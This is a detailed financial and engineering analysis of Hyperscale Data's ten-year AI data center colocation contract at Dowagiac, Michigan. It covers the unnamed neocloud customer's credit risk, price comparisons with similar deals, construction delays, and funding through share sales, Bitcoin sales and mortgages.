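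Two other unnamed customers could be confused with this one. Converge Digest reported that the July announcement about managed AI computing concerned a prospective customer, also in California, that operates globally and wants to run frontier AI models. That description does not apply to the neocloud that signed in June. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 on the installation of Nvidia servers at Dowagiac for a Silicon Valley cloud company. According to the 8-K, the group has no other material relationship with the June customer, which suggests that the two are different companies, unless the earlier work was too small to be material or had ended.

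Because the customer is anonymous, nobody outside the two companies can look up its debts, its backers or its own customers. Anonymity isn't a bad sign in itself, though. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a ten-year lease in November with another unnamed AI cloud provider.

### What Alliance would lose if the customer failed

The security deposit initially equals only one to one and a half months of fees, and it will shrink to about $3.7 million by the second contract year.

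If the customer stopped paying halfway through that second year, in mid-2028, Alliance would have collected about $90 million before running costs, assuming a flat fee. That is less than the $100 million or more that management expects to spend on the Michigan site, though the customer's fit-out payments would narrow the gap. Alliance could not count on getting the other $510 million due over the rest of the initial term. A bankrupt US company can reject a contract, leaving the other side with a claim for damages that ranks behind secured lenders and is often paid only in small part.

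Alliance would still have a finished data center, so its loss would depend on how soon it found another customer and at what price. If the space stood empty for a year and the next customer paid a fifth less, Alliance would lose $60 million that year and $12 million in each of the next seven and a half years, for a total of about $146 million after applying the deposit. With a fee that rises 3 percent a year, the total would be about $122 million.

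If the customer failed, however, the building might still stay in use. Chips earn nothing without power and cooling, so a bankrupt neocloud that still had paying users would want to stay, and so might a lender that had seized the chips. The colocation fee is also a fairly small part of the cost of running them. According to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, physical and electrical infrastructure typically makes up 30 to 50 percent of a data center's capital cost. Most of the rest goes on servers, chips and networking, which the customer has to buy for the Dowagiac site.

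At roughly $35 million per megawatt, filling 20 megawatts with recent Nvidia chips would cost around $700 million. The customer has paid $10.6 million, about 1.5 percent of that, which is little evidence that it can raise the rest.

### How neoclouds pay for ten-year commitments

A neocloud commits to a building for longer than its users commit to renting the chips inside. Boost Run, for example, signed a five-year, $525.6 million contract with the AI developer Cohere, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. Five years is long for a business that also rents chips by the hour, but it would cover only half of the initial term at Dowagiac.

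In the early 2030s, the customer would therefore have to find new users for five-year-old chips or borrow again to replace them. Newer chips will do far more work for the same electricity, so the old ones will probably rent for much less, but the colocation fee won't fall. About half of the fees for the initial term, or $275 million to $300 million, come due in its last five years.

Some neoclouds lose money even on new contracts. Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), a running survey of the industry, gives the example of ChronoScale, which billed $41.5 million in the quarter to August 31 for services that cost it $45.6 million to provide. Another neocloud, QumulusAI, puts its chips in colocation halls and sells time on them, much as the Dowagiac customer plans to do. QumulusAI billed $6.7 million in the June quarter, although it later said its signed contracts were worth $523.4 million.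 The Dowagiac customer would owe $11 million to $15 million a quarter in fees. A neocloud with QumulusAI's revenue could not pay that much until it had many more chips running and users paying for them.

So most neoclouds depend on borrowing, which became harder during the fall of 2026. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a comparison of AI cloud providers, described investors as eager to invest and the supply of AI chips as exhausted. By October 25, Second Order called conditions "tightening." Nebius, one of the largest listed neoclouds, had taken a 364-day, $3.5 billion loan from Citi with an interest margin that rises every 90 days. High-yield bonds could have replaced the loan with longer-term debt, but investors in those bonds were waiting until after the US midterm elections.

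Lenders also want more than a neocloud's promise to pay. Crusoe borrowed against gas generators, and Lambda buys its chips with loans that pay out only as each data hall starts operating. If the Dowagiac customer has a loan like Lambda's, a late delivery by Alliance would delay both the customer's funding and its revenue. The customer could then be short of cash by winter, even if it was financially sound in June.

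On December 2, Gibson (2026) reported in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* that the research firm GlobalData takes a similar view. Revenue had more than doubled at both Nebius and CoreWeave, the two listed companies GlobalData examined, and the AI developer Anthropic had committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda during the year. Even so, GlobalData found that neoclouds spend far more cash than they generate and that their net debt has risen sharply since January. It expects that those without strong backing will have to merge or find a buyer. A takeover could help Alliance if the buyer had more money and wanted the space.

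Some neoclouds also get financial support from their suppliers, which makes it easier for them to borrow. But GlobalData warns that a fall in demand could hurt chip makers, neoclouds, their customers and their lenders at once. Alliance would then be looking for a replacement customer while demand was weak, and the assumption of one empty year and a 20 percent price cut could easily be too mild.

None of this shows that the Dowagiac customer is financially weak, and demand for computing was very strong when it signed. But Hyperscale Data has disclosed little about the customer except that it is a neocloud, and that doesn't show it can pay for ten years.

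### How a guarantee from a stronger company works

Other Bitcoin miners have had the same problem with young customers, and several have solved it with Google's help. In September 2025, Cipher Mining agreed to host 168 megawatts of computers in Colorado City, Texas, for Fluidstack, an AI cloud start-up. The contract is worth about $3 billion over ten years. Google agreed to "backstop" $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, meaning it will pay up to that amount if Fluidstack doesn't.

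Cipher needed the guarantee because it planned to borrow for the construction. Lenders to large data center projects look at the tenant's creditworthiness as well as the property's value, according to *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden. They would not lend much against a start-up's promise to pay rent until 2036, so a guarantee like Google's should let the owner borrow more, and at a lower interest rate.

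In return for its guarantee, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for about 24 million Cipher shares, or 5.4 percent of the company according to Weiss (2025). Google also backs $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to another miner, TeraWulf, in western New York. TipRanks reports that the warrants Google received for this raised its potential stake in TeraWulf to about 14 percent. The miner's shareholders therefore pay for much of the guarantee by giving up part of the company.

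Google's guarantee covers less than half of the contracted revenue in each of these deals, but it roughly equals the cost of construction. The guarantee comes to $8.3 million per megawatt at Cipher's site and $8.9 million at TeraWulf's. In a later project at Abernathy, Texas, Google is backing $1.3 billion for 168 megawatts, or $7.7 million per megawatt, according to Paul, Weiss, TeraWulf's lawyers. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Expands AI Infrastructure With $9.5 Billion Fluidstack Joint Venture* (2025) reported that TeraWulf expected that project to cost $8 million to $10 million per megawatt. The guarantee is meant to protect the lenders, who would probably get their money back if Fluidstack failed, but the miner's profit would still be at risk.

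A guarantee on this scale for 20 megawatts would be worth $150 million to $180 million, more than enough to cover a $100 million construction bill. The Dowagiac deposit, the only security mentioned in the 8-K, is $280,000 per megawatt, about a thirtieth of the per-megawatt value of Google's guarantee to Cipher.

Applied Digital, which began by hosting Bitcoin miners, leases 400 megawatts in North Dakota to CoreWeave without a guarantee from a company like Google. Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital's AI Infrastructure Financing Model* describes a $50 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) on those leases. This is less than one month's average rent, so a small deposit like the one at Dowagiac isn't unusual. Unlike the Dowagiac tenant, CoreWeave is a listed company with published accounts, and the subsidiary that rents the space has refinanced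 with debt rated A3, which is investment grade.

Even a strong backer does not ensure that a project gets built. The neocloud TensorWave's $6.5 billion lease at a Texas campus relies on the credit of the chip maker AMD, but the leased hall still had no construction funding at the end of October, according to Second Order.

Hyperscale Data can start building without a guarantee because it expects to raise most of the money by selling its own shares. The drawback is that no construction lender has to approve the customer first. Lenders to Cipher and TeraWulf had reason to examine the tenant, the guarantee and the full contract. Hyperscale Data's shareholders are relying on management to have checked the customer and the contract.

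### How the price compares

The table below compares average prices over each deal's initial term. The figures for the first Cipher lease come from Cipher Mining, and those for its later, smaller lease come from a Cipher Mining release (2025). Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice by Fluidstack's lawyers, gives the figures for TeraWulf's New York site. The Applied Digital figures come from News Dakota.

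| Site owner and customer | Megawatts | Initial term | Value of initial term | Average price per kilowatt-month | Support for the customer's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance, unnamed neocloud (flat fee) | 20 | 10 years | $600 million | $250 | $5.6 million deposit |
| Alliance, unnamed neocloud (fee rising 3% a year) | 20 | 10 years | $512 million | $213 | $5.6 million deposit |
| Cipher, Fluidstack (first lease) | 168 | 10 years | $3.0 billion | $149 | Google, $1.4 billion |
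| Cipher, Fluidstack (second lease) | 39 | 10 years | $830 million | $177 | Google, $333 million |
| TeraWulf, Fluidstack (New York) | 360 | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $155 | Google, $3.2 billion |
| TeraWulf joint venture, Fluidstack (Abernathy) | 168 | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $188 | Google, $1.3 billion |
| Applied Digital, CoreWeave | 400 | About 15 years | $11 billion | $153 | $50 million letter of credit |
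| Giga Energy, unnamed AI cloud provider | 60 | 10 years | $1.0 billion | $139 | Not reported |

Abernathy's 25-year average makes it look more expensive than it is, because the fee rises every year and the average includes many later years when it is high. If the annual increase is 3 percent, the first ten years average about $148, almost the same as Cipher's price.

The Cipher and TeraWulf deals also help with a question that the 8-K leaves open, which is whether the Dowagiac fee rises. Both have two five-year extensions, like the Dowagiac contract, and both companies' totals are public with and without them. If a fee grows by the same percentage *g* every year, then:

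revenue in years 11 to 20 = revenue in years 1 to 10 × (1 + *g*)¹⁰

Cipher's contract brings in $3 billion in the first ten years and would bring in $4 billion in the next ten, an annual increase of about 2.9 percent. TeraWulf's figures are $6.7 billion and $9.3 billion, or about 3.3 percent a year. A fee rising about 3 percent a year therefore seems normal for this kind of deal. That makes $512 million a better estimate of revenue from the Dowagiac initial term than $600 million, and $213 a better price to compare with the others.

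The Dowagiac price is high either way. At $213, it is 20 percent above the smaller Cipher lease and about 40 percent above the large ones. The result is nearly the same over all 20 years, a comparison that needs no assumption about annual increases. Dowagiac averages $250, compared with $185 for TeraWulf and $174 for Cipher.

### Why the customer might pay more

Electricity could account for the whole difference between the Dowagiac and Cipher averages. Subtracting electricity at the illustrative rate of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour lowers the Dowagiac average from $250 to $174, the same as Cipher's 20-year average. The exact match is a coincidence, but the size of the effect is about right.

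This explanation works only if the other prices exclude electricity, and TeraWulf's almost certainly does. Its first two New York leases, for about 200 megawatts, bring in $3.7 billion over ten years, or $370 million a year, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025). TeraWulf expects to keep about $315 million of that each year after the site's running costs, Live Bitcoin News reports. The remaining $55 million would cover 200 megawatts of electricity around the clock only if power cost about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and nothing was spent on cooling, staff or repairs.

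The high price at Dowagiac is therefore evidence that the $1.2 billion includes electricity, whether or not the customer pays for it separately. That would be a legitimate explanation for the price, but it would disappoint shareholders.

Small deals also tend to cost more per kilowatt, because the owner spreads engineering, security and staff over fewer kilowatts. Cipher's 39-megawatt lease costs 19 percent more per kilowatt than its 168-megawatt lease with the same customer at the same site. Part of that difference may come from a general rise in prices during the two months between the leases. Giga Energy's lease, the newest and cheapest in the table, is evidence against a large rise since then. But its 60 megawatts may be the site's total power, in which case its price would be about $181 at a PUE of 1.3.

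A neocloud with chips on order benefits from faster delivery because chips lose value while they sit unused. Alliance aimed to deliver 10 megawatts in 90 days and the rest in 180, while Cipher allowed about 14 months for its 39 megawatts. If $700 million of chips lose their value evenly over five years, each month of delay costs nearly $12 million. The Dowagiac customer would pay about $86 million more over ten years than it would at the price of Cipher's smaller lease. That would make sense if Dowagiac got its chips running seven or eight months sooner, but not if Alliance ran very late.

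One-time payments can't account for much of the gap between this deal's monthly price and TeraWulf's, since they would have to make up more than $300 million of the $1.2 billion to close it.

The more worrying possibility is that Alliance charges more because the customer is a bad risk. Cipher and TeraWulf gave up part of their companies in exchange for Google's guarantee, and Alliance may have taken a higher fee instead. Compared with Cipher's smaller lease, the premium is about $8.6 million a year. If the customer's early failure would cause a loss of $122 million to $146 million, the premium would cover a 6 or 7 percent chance of failure each year. Companies with junk credit ratings default at a long-run average of about 4 percent a year, so the full premium would be reasonable compensation for a fairly risky customer. But most of it probably reflects electricity, speed and small size,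 which leaves less to cover the risk of default.

If they do, Alliance is getting little or nothing extra for taking on a customer with no known guarantor. A price above the market would also give the customer a reason to ask for a lower one once AI data centers become easier to find, and Alliance would have only the deposit and the undisclosed termination terms to bargain with.

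## Turning the Bitcoin mine into an AI data center on schedule

Alliance missed its first target, which was to deliver 10 megawatts by September 21, 2026. In early November, Hyperscale Data still expected to switch on that capacity in December, and as of December 5 there was no public confirmation that Alliance had delivered it. The customer is probably paying the high price at Dowagiac partly for speed, so the delay takes away some of what it agreed to buy.

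### From 8,000 small machines to 150 large cabinets

The 28 megawatts that went to Bitcoin would have run about 8,000 mining machines at three or four kilowatts each. If the customer installs current Nvidia systems, which draw about 130 kilowatts per cabinet, 20 megawatts will power only about 150 cabinets. Each cabinet would use as much electricity as roughly 100 American homes.

The building has enough floor space. Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data*, a directory entry for the site, lists the existing data center at about 100,000 of the building's 617,000 square feet. Hyperscale Data plans to refit about 60,000 square feet for the contract. Averaged over those areas, power per square foot rises by about a fifth, from 280 watts to 333. The hard part is removing the new heat, because nearly all of it comes from a few rows of cabinets.

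The amount of air or water needed to carry that heat away follows from a simple formula:

flow = heat ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a material by one degree. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, cooling a 130-kilowatt cabinet takes about 7.2 cubic meters of air per second. That is a 12-mile-an-hour wind through the entire front of a cabinet packed with electronics. About two liters of water per second would remove the same heat with the same temperature rise.

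In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant runs through metal plates attached to the chips and then through a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to a second loop of pipes leading to coolers outdoors. In Michigan, that second loop also needs protection from freezing. Liquid typically removes only 80 to 90 percent of the heat, so the hall still needs a lot of air cooling. The remaining heat could be 20 kilowatts per cabinet, as much as five or six mining machines produce.

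Backup power has to cover the cooling as well as the computers. If the pumps stop, chips this powerful can overheat within a minute or so, too soon for an operator to react. Batteries therefore power both the computers and the pumps for the short time it takes generators to start. At a PUE of 1.3, each 10-megawatt phase would draw 13 megawatts, which would require five 3-megawatt generators and probably a sixth as a spare.

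Generators can be slow to obtain. A Michigan FAQ on data centers (Wayne Forward, 2026) lists pollution from fossil-fueled generators among the possible local effects. Large diesel generators generally need a state air permit, so permit records could show outsiders roughly how much backup power Alliance is installing.

Some new sites rely more on batteries. The construction magazine ENR reports that because developer Related Digital's Michigan campus has battery storage, it will have 12 emergency generators, compared with nearly 600 for an ordinary data center of similar size. Alliance could save time with a similar design if the customer accepts it. A colocation contract usually sets the level of backup in its attached schedules, but Hyperscale Data left those out of the public exhibit.

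The customer usually installs much of the networking, unlike the power and cooling. Chips working on the same job exchange data constantly, so the cabinets need thousands of short fiber links between them. The host normally provides the routes for those cables and at least two separate fiber connections to the outside world. Hyperscale Data, the host at Dowagiac, may be doing more than that, because in June it included networking equipment in its planned spending, along with electrical distribution and cooling.

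### Testing before the handover

Alliance must commission each phase as well as build it. Engineers usually test major equipment at the factory and inspect it when it arrives. They then check the installation, start each machine, test each system on its own, and finally test everything together.

The final test uses load banks, large heaters that draw power and give off heat as the computers will. With the hall at full load, engineers cut the utility supply to see whether the batteries hold and the generators take over. They also shut down pumps and coolers to check that the spares start. Before these tests, they must flush the pipes thoroughly, because even a little construction debris can block the narrow channels in the cooling plates on the chips.

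For a 10-megawatt hall, this work can easily take several weeks. Contractors can shorten it by using factory-built power modules, which arrive partly tested. The contract requires power modules in both phases, which helps explain how Alliance could propose a 90-day schedule.

A 90-day conversion would still have been exceptionally fast. Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days, by its own account, to build a data center in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in 2024, one of the best-known quick projects. That project was much larger than the one at Dowagiac, but xAI also had far more money and used temporary power and cooling equipment.

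### A budget of $5 million to $6 million per megawatt

Management expects the Michigan work to cost more than $100 million. In June, the company set a target of about $120 million for the reserve account meant to fund it. For 20 megawatts, these figures work out to $5 million to $6 million per megawatt. The account can also fund other work on the campus, so the whole $120 million may not go toward this contract.

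That is cheap for an AI data center. TeraWulf expected its Abernathy project to cost $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, and new AI data centers in the United States often cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, excluding chips. Enki AI's figure is more than $20 million, but it may include equipment that the customer supplies at Dowagiac.

Alliance saves money because it already has the building, the land and a grid connection. But power and cooling equipment usually makes up well over half the cost of a new data center, and Alliance has to buy most of it. Sixty percent of $10 million to $15 million is $6 million to $9 million, so the Dowagiac budget is at or below the bottom of that range even with no building to pay for.

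The budget might be enough. Alliance may be able to reuse transformers and other electrical equipment from the mine, and the customer's one-time fit-out payments may cover work that the budget leaves out. The customer may also have accepted less backup than usual. Otherwise, the budget is probably too low. At TeraWulf's expected cost per megawatt, 20 megawatts would cost $160 million to $200 million, which is $40 million to $100 million more than Hyperscale Data has budgeted.

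### Why mining had to stop

Hyperscale Data's September estimate implies a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.3. At that ratio, the first 20 megawatts of computing load would draw about 26 megawatts in total, nearly all of the existing supply of about 30. The ratio is inferred from rounded figures for a larger future campus, not measured at the building. It could be lower, because Hyperscale Data also wrote that the full 52 megawatts would need "no more than approximately 20%" of the future supply.

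The supply has to cover the hour of highest demand in the year, though, and cooling systems use the most power on hot afternoons. If the ratio rose to 1.45 on such a day, the site would draw 29 megawatts. Any mining machines still running would have to be switched off, and even the AI computers would have very little margin. The first summer with both phases full will be a better test of the supply than a handover in December, when Michigan is cold.

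The power shortage meant mining had to end by the time Phase 2 started. Phase 1 needs only about 13 megawatts, which would have left about 17 for mining, but Hyperscale Data turned off every machine on September 1. It said it wanted to free the building's space, staff and money for the conversion, as well as its electricity. Electrical equipment is also much easier to replace when it isn't carrying power, and mining fans pull in large amounts of dusty outside air, which is a nuisance in a hall under construction.

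In September 2025, Hyperscale Data (2025) announced an earlier AI build-out at the site and said mining would continue uninterrupted during the work. The change to a full shutdown a year later suggests that the June contract required much more disruptive construction, or that the customer's inspection found problems with working around a running mine.

The shutdown probably cost the company little. Its mining across all sites brought in about $1.9 million a month in 2025 and lost money after expenses. Hyperscale Data also expects a gain from selling the machines. But the Dowagiac building has had almost no income since September 1, because mining has ended and Phase 1 brings in no monthly fees, so the company has a strong reason to finish quickly.

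### The site's earlier AI hosting

The Dowagiac site had housed some AI computers before June. In 2025 it had seven cabinets for them at about 40 kilowatts each, or about 280 kilowatts in total. The contract calls for about 70 times as much power. A single 130-kilowatt cabinet would use nearly half as much power as the seven old ones combined.

By late September 2025, the site was running 16 servers with Nvidia chips in a dedicated hall. A standard eight-chip server of that period draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 16 would have used about 160 kilowatts, less than 1 percent of what Alliance now has to provide.

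From running those servers, the staff would have learned something about serving AI customers, who expect their computers to stay on, though much less about the new systems. Good air cooling, sometimes with a water-cooled door on the back of the cabinet, can handle a 40-kilowatt cabinet but not a 130-kilowatt one. The earlier hosting shows that AI computers can run at Dowagiac, but it is weak evidence that Alliance can build and operate a large liquid-cooled hall.

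The company's 2025 build-out is not very encouraging either. Hyperscale Data began preparing in September 2025 to install Nvidia's Blackwell servers, then the latest generation, but the site was still mainly a Bitcoin mine the following spring. The company did not yet have the neocloud's contract, though, so it had less reason to hurry.

### How the schedule slipped

Hyperscale Data started buying equipment before it had a signed customer. By May 2026 it had prepaid for equipment to support half of a planned 30-megawatt AI build-out, according to *Hyperscale Data Orders Equipment for 30MW Michigan AI Campus*. The 30 megawatts must refer to the site's total power, since a 30-megawatt supply can't both run and cool 30 megawatts of computers. Half of that total, 15 megawatts, would support about 11.5 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.3, enough for Phase 1.

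Equipment paid for in May would not necessarily arrive by September, because data center builders have often waited a year or more for large transformers, switchgear (which controls and protects electrical circuits) and generators. The schedule could work only if suppliers had the main items in stock or could build them unusually fast.

By early September the schedule was already in serious doubt. When Hyperscale Data announced that mining had stopped, it described progress on "engineering design and equipment procurement," which are early stages of a construction project. Alliance still had to install and test the equipment, with less than three weeks left before the target date. Hyperscale Data may have been referring partly to Phase 2, but it didn't mention testing Phase 1 or handing it over.

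On September 17, four days before the target, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced in the title of a progress update that its investment in Alliance and the Dowagiac site had passed $70 million. That amount may include years of earlier spending, because the group had been mining Bitcoin at the site since 2021, and it may include payments for equipment that had not arrived. If all of it had gone into the AI conversion, it would be 58 to 70 percent of the planned budget.

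A company about to deliver its first 10 megawatts would probably have put that in the title instead.

September 21 then passed. On November 3, the company was targeting December for the first 10 megawatts, according to Basis Desk's *Hyperscale Data Holds $50.6M in Bitcoin and Cash* (2026). A week later it still expected to bring them online that month, as Basis Desk's *Hyperscale Data Sells Remaining Bitcoin for $16M* (2026) reported. A report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) also has the December target. These reports all rest on what the company announced, so they don't amount to independent confirmation. (The Chinese report also repeats the common mistake of assigning the $1.2 billion to the first 10 years.)

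Delivery in December would make Phase 1 10 to 14 weeks late. The phase would have taken 161 to 191 days from signing, about as long as Alliance had allowed for both phases together. At $186 to $250 per kilowatt-month, Alliance would have missed roughly $4 million to $8 million in fees. That is a small part of a ten-year contract, though a new customer may care more about when it can start earning money from its chips.

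The reason for the delay is not public. Late equipment is an obvious possibility, especially given the stage procurement had reached in September. The customer may also have asked for design changes after its inspection, or its chips may not have been ready. What Alliance owes under the contract's undisclosed terms could depend on who caused the delay, so it is too early to assume that the customer has a claim.

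Phase 2 is now very likely to be late too. Its target date is December 20, but the November updates that Basis Desk summarized gave a December date only for the first 10 megawatts. If Alliance keeps the original 90-day gap between the phases, Phase 2 would arrive in March 2027. It might go faster, because the crews will have done the same job once and some of the equipment may already be on site. But they will have to work next to a hall of running AI computers, where mistakes could be very expensive.

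### What would confirm delivery

In its November updates, the company referred to "energizing" the first 10 megawatts, which may not mean delivering them. Energizing a hall means connecting its equipment to live power, which engineers have to do before they can finish testing the systems. Alliance could therefore switch on the power in December, as targeted, and still not hand over the space until January or February. The monthly fees start only on delivery.

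Hyperscale Data planned to file its third-quarter report by November 23 and hold an investor day on the same date. 金融界 reported that management would use the event to discuss progress toward the December target. The report covers the period up to September 30 but can also describe important later events, so it is a good place to look for a revised schedule or a change to the contract.

| Evidence | When it could appear | What could be mistaken for it |
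|---|---|---|
| A notice that the contract term has started, or a company statement that the customer has accepted Phase 1 | At or soon after handover | An announcement that the hall has power |
| Monthly colocation fees | A small amount in the 2026 annual report, then a full quarter in the report due in May 2027 | The $5 million up-front charge, or fees from the older AI hosting |
| An agreed new date for either phase | In a quarterly report, or in an 8-K if the change is material | A new forecast in a press release |

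The fees would be the most convincing evidence of delivery, because an auditor checks the annual accounts and a customer is unlikely to pay for space it hasn't received. A full quarter of Phase 1 fees should be about $5.6 million to $7.5 million. If Alliance delivered on December 15, the 2026 accounts would include only about $1 million in fees. The up-front charge is nearly as large as a quarter's fees, so a jump in data center revenue would not show delivery without a description of what the customer paid for.

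The group's 84 percent revenue growth in the third quarter is even weaker evidence. The growth is measured against the same quarter of 2025, although the title of a November 16 release calls it "Quarter over Quarter" (Hyperscale Data, 2026), which suggests a comparison with the second quarter. None of the growth can have come from the new contract's monthly fees, because Alliance had not delivered Phase 1 by the end of September.

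Hyperscale Data's monthly progress reports could settle most of this. The company said in June that they would start in July and cover construction progress and spending. A useful report would give the number of megawatts that have passed the final full-load test and the number the customer has accepted. Spending alone is a poor measure of either, since a nearly finished hall can wait months for one missing transformer.

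## How the company is paying for the construction

Management expects the Dowagiac work to cost more than $100 million, a large sum for a company of this size. Hyperscale Data's market value was about $282 million, according to an undated profile that the data service Boardroom Alpha publishes beside the company's *Form 8-K* (2026). The profile also shows that shareholders lost 78 percent over one year and more than 95 percent over three.

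The market value may since have fallen well below $282 million. The shares traded between $0.19 and $0.60 in the 29 days to September 8 and ended that period at $0.19, eleven weeks after Hyperscale Data signed the contract, according to the filings tracker Earnings Feed. If the $282 million dates from when the price was near $0.60, the company was worth about $90 million at $0.19, less than the construction bill. That would fit with a remark by Basis Desk that the company's liquid assets had at some earlier point exceeded its market value.

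The company's own money has been shrinking too. On June 24 it held about $94.8 million in cash, restricted cash, Bitcoin and silver. (Restricted cash is money the company can't spend freely, often because a lender has a claim on it.) By November 1 it had $34.1 million in cash and restricted cash and $16.5 million in Bitcoin, a total of $50.6 million. The November total leaves out any silver, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. But the company was raising money by selling shares during those months, so it probably used more than the $44 million difference.

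By mid-September, Hyperscale Data had put more than $70 million into Alliance and the site. An optimistic estimate, which assumes that all of that went into the AI conversion and that the budget is $100 million to $120 million, would leave $30 million to $50 million still to spend, roughly what the company held in November. If 20 megawatts cost as much per megawatt as TeraWulf expected to pay in Texas, the company would still have to spend $90 million to $130 million. Its cash also has to cover the group's debts, overheads and dividends on its 13 percent preferred stock.

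### The reserve account and the new shares

On June 29, Hyperscale Data announced a reserve account with a target of $120 million but did not give an opening balance. The company said that it had started to put money in, that the "vast majority" would go to the Michigan campus, and that it would publish the balance in its monthly reports. An account like this mostly helps investors track the money. Nothing in the announcement would prevent the company from withdrawing cash for something else, whereas a lender's conditions might.

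The customer's $10.6 million, more than half of which is the refundable deposit, covers about a tenth of the budget. The undisclosed fit-out payments could add much more.

Hyperscale Data expected to raise most of the money by selling new shares, and it began preparing before the customer signed. On June 11, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced a transaction with Yorkville, an investment firm that often finances small listed companies in return for shares or debt that converts into shares. A week later, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced an "at-the-market" offering, in which a company gradually sells new shares on the exchange at the market price. The contract followed on June 23. It is normal to arrange funding shortly before a project starts, but anyone who bought shares on news of the contract may have been buying them from the company.

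On October 12, Hyperscale Data (2026) cut the amount it could sell under the offering by $200 million. At $0.26 a share, a price the company used in November, raising that $200 million would have required issuing about 770 million new shares. The cut prevents those sales for now, but it doesn't affect shares already sold, and a company can usually raise such a limit again with a new filing.

### What new shares cost the existing shareholders

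Selling shares causes dilution, which means that each existing share becomes a smaller portion of the company:

portion kept = old shares ÷ (old shares + money raised ÷ sale price)

Suppose the company has 500 million shares, a round number close to what a market value of $282 million at $0.60 a share implies, and sells enough new ones to raise the full $120 million. The effect on someone who owned 1 percent before the sale depends heavily on the price of the new shares.

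| Sale price | New shares needed | Portion left to a 1% holder |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 200 million | 0.71% |
| $0.26 | 462 million | 0.52% |
| $0.19 | 632 million | 0.44% |

Owning a smaller portion of the company isn't automatically a loss for existing shareholders, because the company also has $120 million more. They lose if the company sells the new shares for less than the shares are worth.

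In June the company defended the plan by saying that the offering had a "relatively low cost of capital" and, unlike some alternatives, added no debt. The offering does add no debt, but whether its cost of capital is low depends on the share price. At $0.26 a share, the new shareholders would own 48 percent of the company and therefore of whatever Dowagiac earns. If Alliance contributes $36 million to $48 million a year after running costs, their portion would be $17 million to $23 million. A $120 million loan at 12.5 percent, a rate the company agreed to pay in December 2025, would cost $15 million a year in interest. At $0.60 a share, the new shareholders' portion would be $10 million to $14 million, less than the interest on the loan, which would support the company's claim.

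Selling shares has one big advantage over borrowing for a project that is running late. Shareholders can't foreclose on the building when Alliance has missed a delivery date and has no fees coming in.

### Selling the Bitcoin

The company also used its Bitcoin to raise money without issuing new shares. In late July it held about $71 million of Bitcoin. It sold about 100 coins and opened a credit line secured by others, at an expected variable rate of 4.5 to 5.0 percent, according to The Block's *Hyperscale Data sells 100 bitcoin to fund Michigan AI data center build* (2026). Horne, the chief executive, said at the time that the sale did not reflect a change in the company's long-term view of Bitcoin.

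Two weeks later the company sold another 685 bitcoin for $43 million, according to The Block's *Hyperscale Data sells 685 bitcoin for $43 million* (2026). Ault, the executive chairman, still expected to rebuild the holding over time. By November 8 the company had sold the rest. NewsBTC's *Hyperscale Data Sells Remaining Bitcoin Reserve to Fund Michigan AI Buildout* (2026) puts total sales since late July at roughly 1,113 bitcoin and $74.4 million. The smaller sales in between can be estimated from those totals.

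| When | Bitcoin sold | Proceeds | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | About 100 | About $6.5 million (The Block's estimate) | $64,800 |
| Mid-August | 685 | $43 million | $62,800 |
| Between mid-August and early November | About 116 (by subtraction) | About $9 million | $77,000 |
| November 8 | 211.56 | $16 million | $76,000 |
| Total | About 1,113 | $74.4 million | $66,800 |

The company sold 685 bitcoins in August for about $43 million. In November, they would have brought in about $52 million, $9 million more, while borrowing $43 million against them at 5 percent for those 12 weeks would have cost about $500,000. But a company with a building to finish probably shouldn't take the risk of borrowing against Bitcoin. Lenders rarely advance its full value, and if the price had dropped, the company would have had to add collateral or sell at a lower price.

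In just over three months, the company went from selling about a tenth of its Bitcoin to selling all of it. That speed is better evidence of its financial position than the price is. Horne said in November that he wanted to limit exposure to market swings, which may be true, but the company also needed the cash.

Not all of the $74.4 million went into the building. In August the company said it had reduced its debt by about $30 million, and it also planned to use part of the November proceeds for debt. If the $30 million came entirely from Bitcoin, at most about $44 million was left for Dowagiac. The credit line has probably either ended or been secured with other assets, since the company no longer has a Bitcoin reserve to pledge. It still mines in Montana, so it will get some new Bitcoin.

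### The mortgages on the Dowagiac site

Alliance has already pledged the site to lenders. On December 2, 2025, its parent borrowed from three funds managed by the investment firm JGB, and Alliance and Sentinum guaranteed the debt. Hyperscale Data's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a second mortgage that Alliance granted on its Dowagiac property that day. That mortgage supplements one from December 2023, which supports an earlier loan agreement. Ault & Company, an affiliate of Hyperscale Data, is a party to that agreement, so the site may be collateral for the affiliate's borrowing as well as the group's own.

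The 2025 loan was small and expensive. Hyperscale Data owed $12.77 million but received $12 million before expenses, because the lenders kept $768,000 as a discount. The interest rate is 12.5 percent, but with the discount and repayment due on November 30, 2027, the loan costs about 16 percent a year. The company also had to provide a mortgage, two guarantees and $15.96 million of Bitcoin as collateral, equal to 125 percent of the loan. These terms show that lenders consider the company a risky borrower.

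The lenders can also convert the debt into shares, at the lower of $0.3235 and 85 percent of the lowest daily average price over three trading days. This kind of formula can cause severe losses for shareholders, because the debt converts into more shares as the price falls, and selling those shares pushes the price down further. The agreement sets a floor of $0.30, which limits the total to about 43 million shares. In exchange, if the formula price is below the floor at the end of a month, the lenders can demand repayment of up to $250,000 during the next month. With the shares at $0.19, the formula gives about $0.16, so the lenders would have that right.

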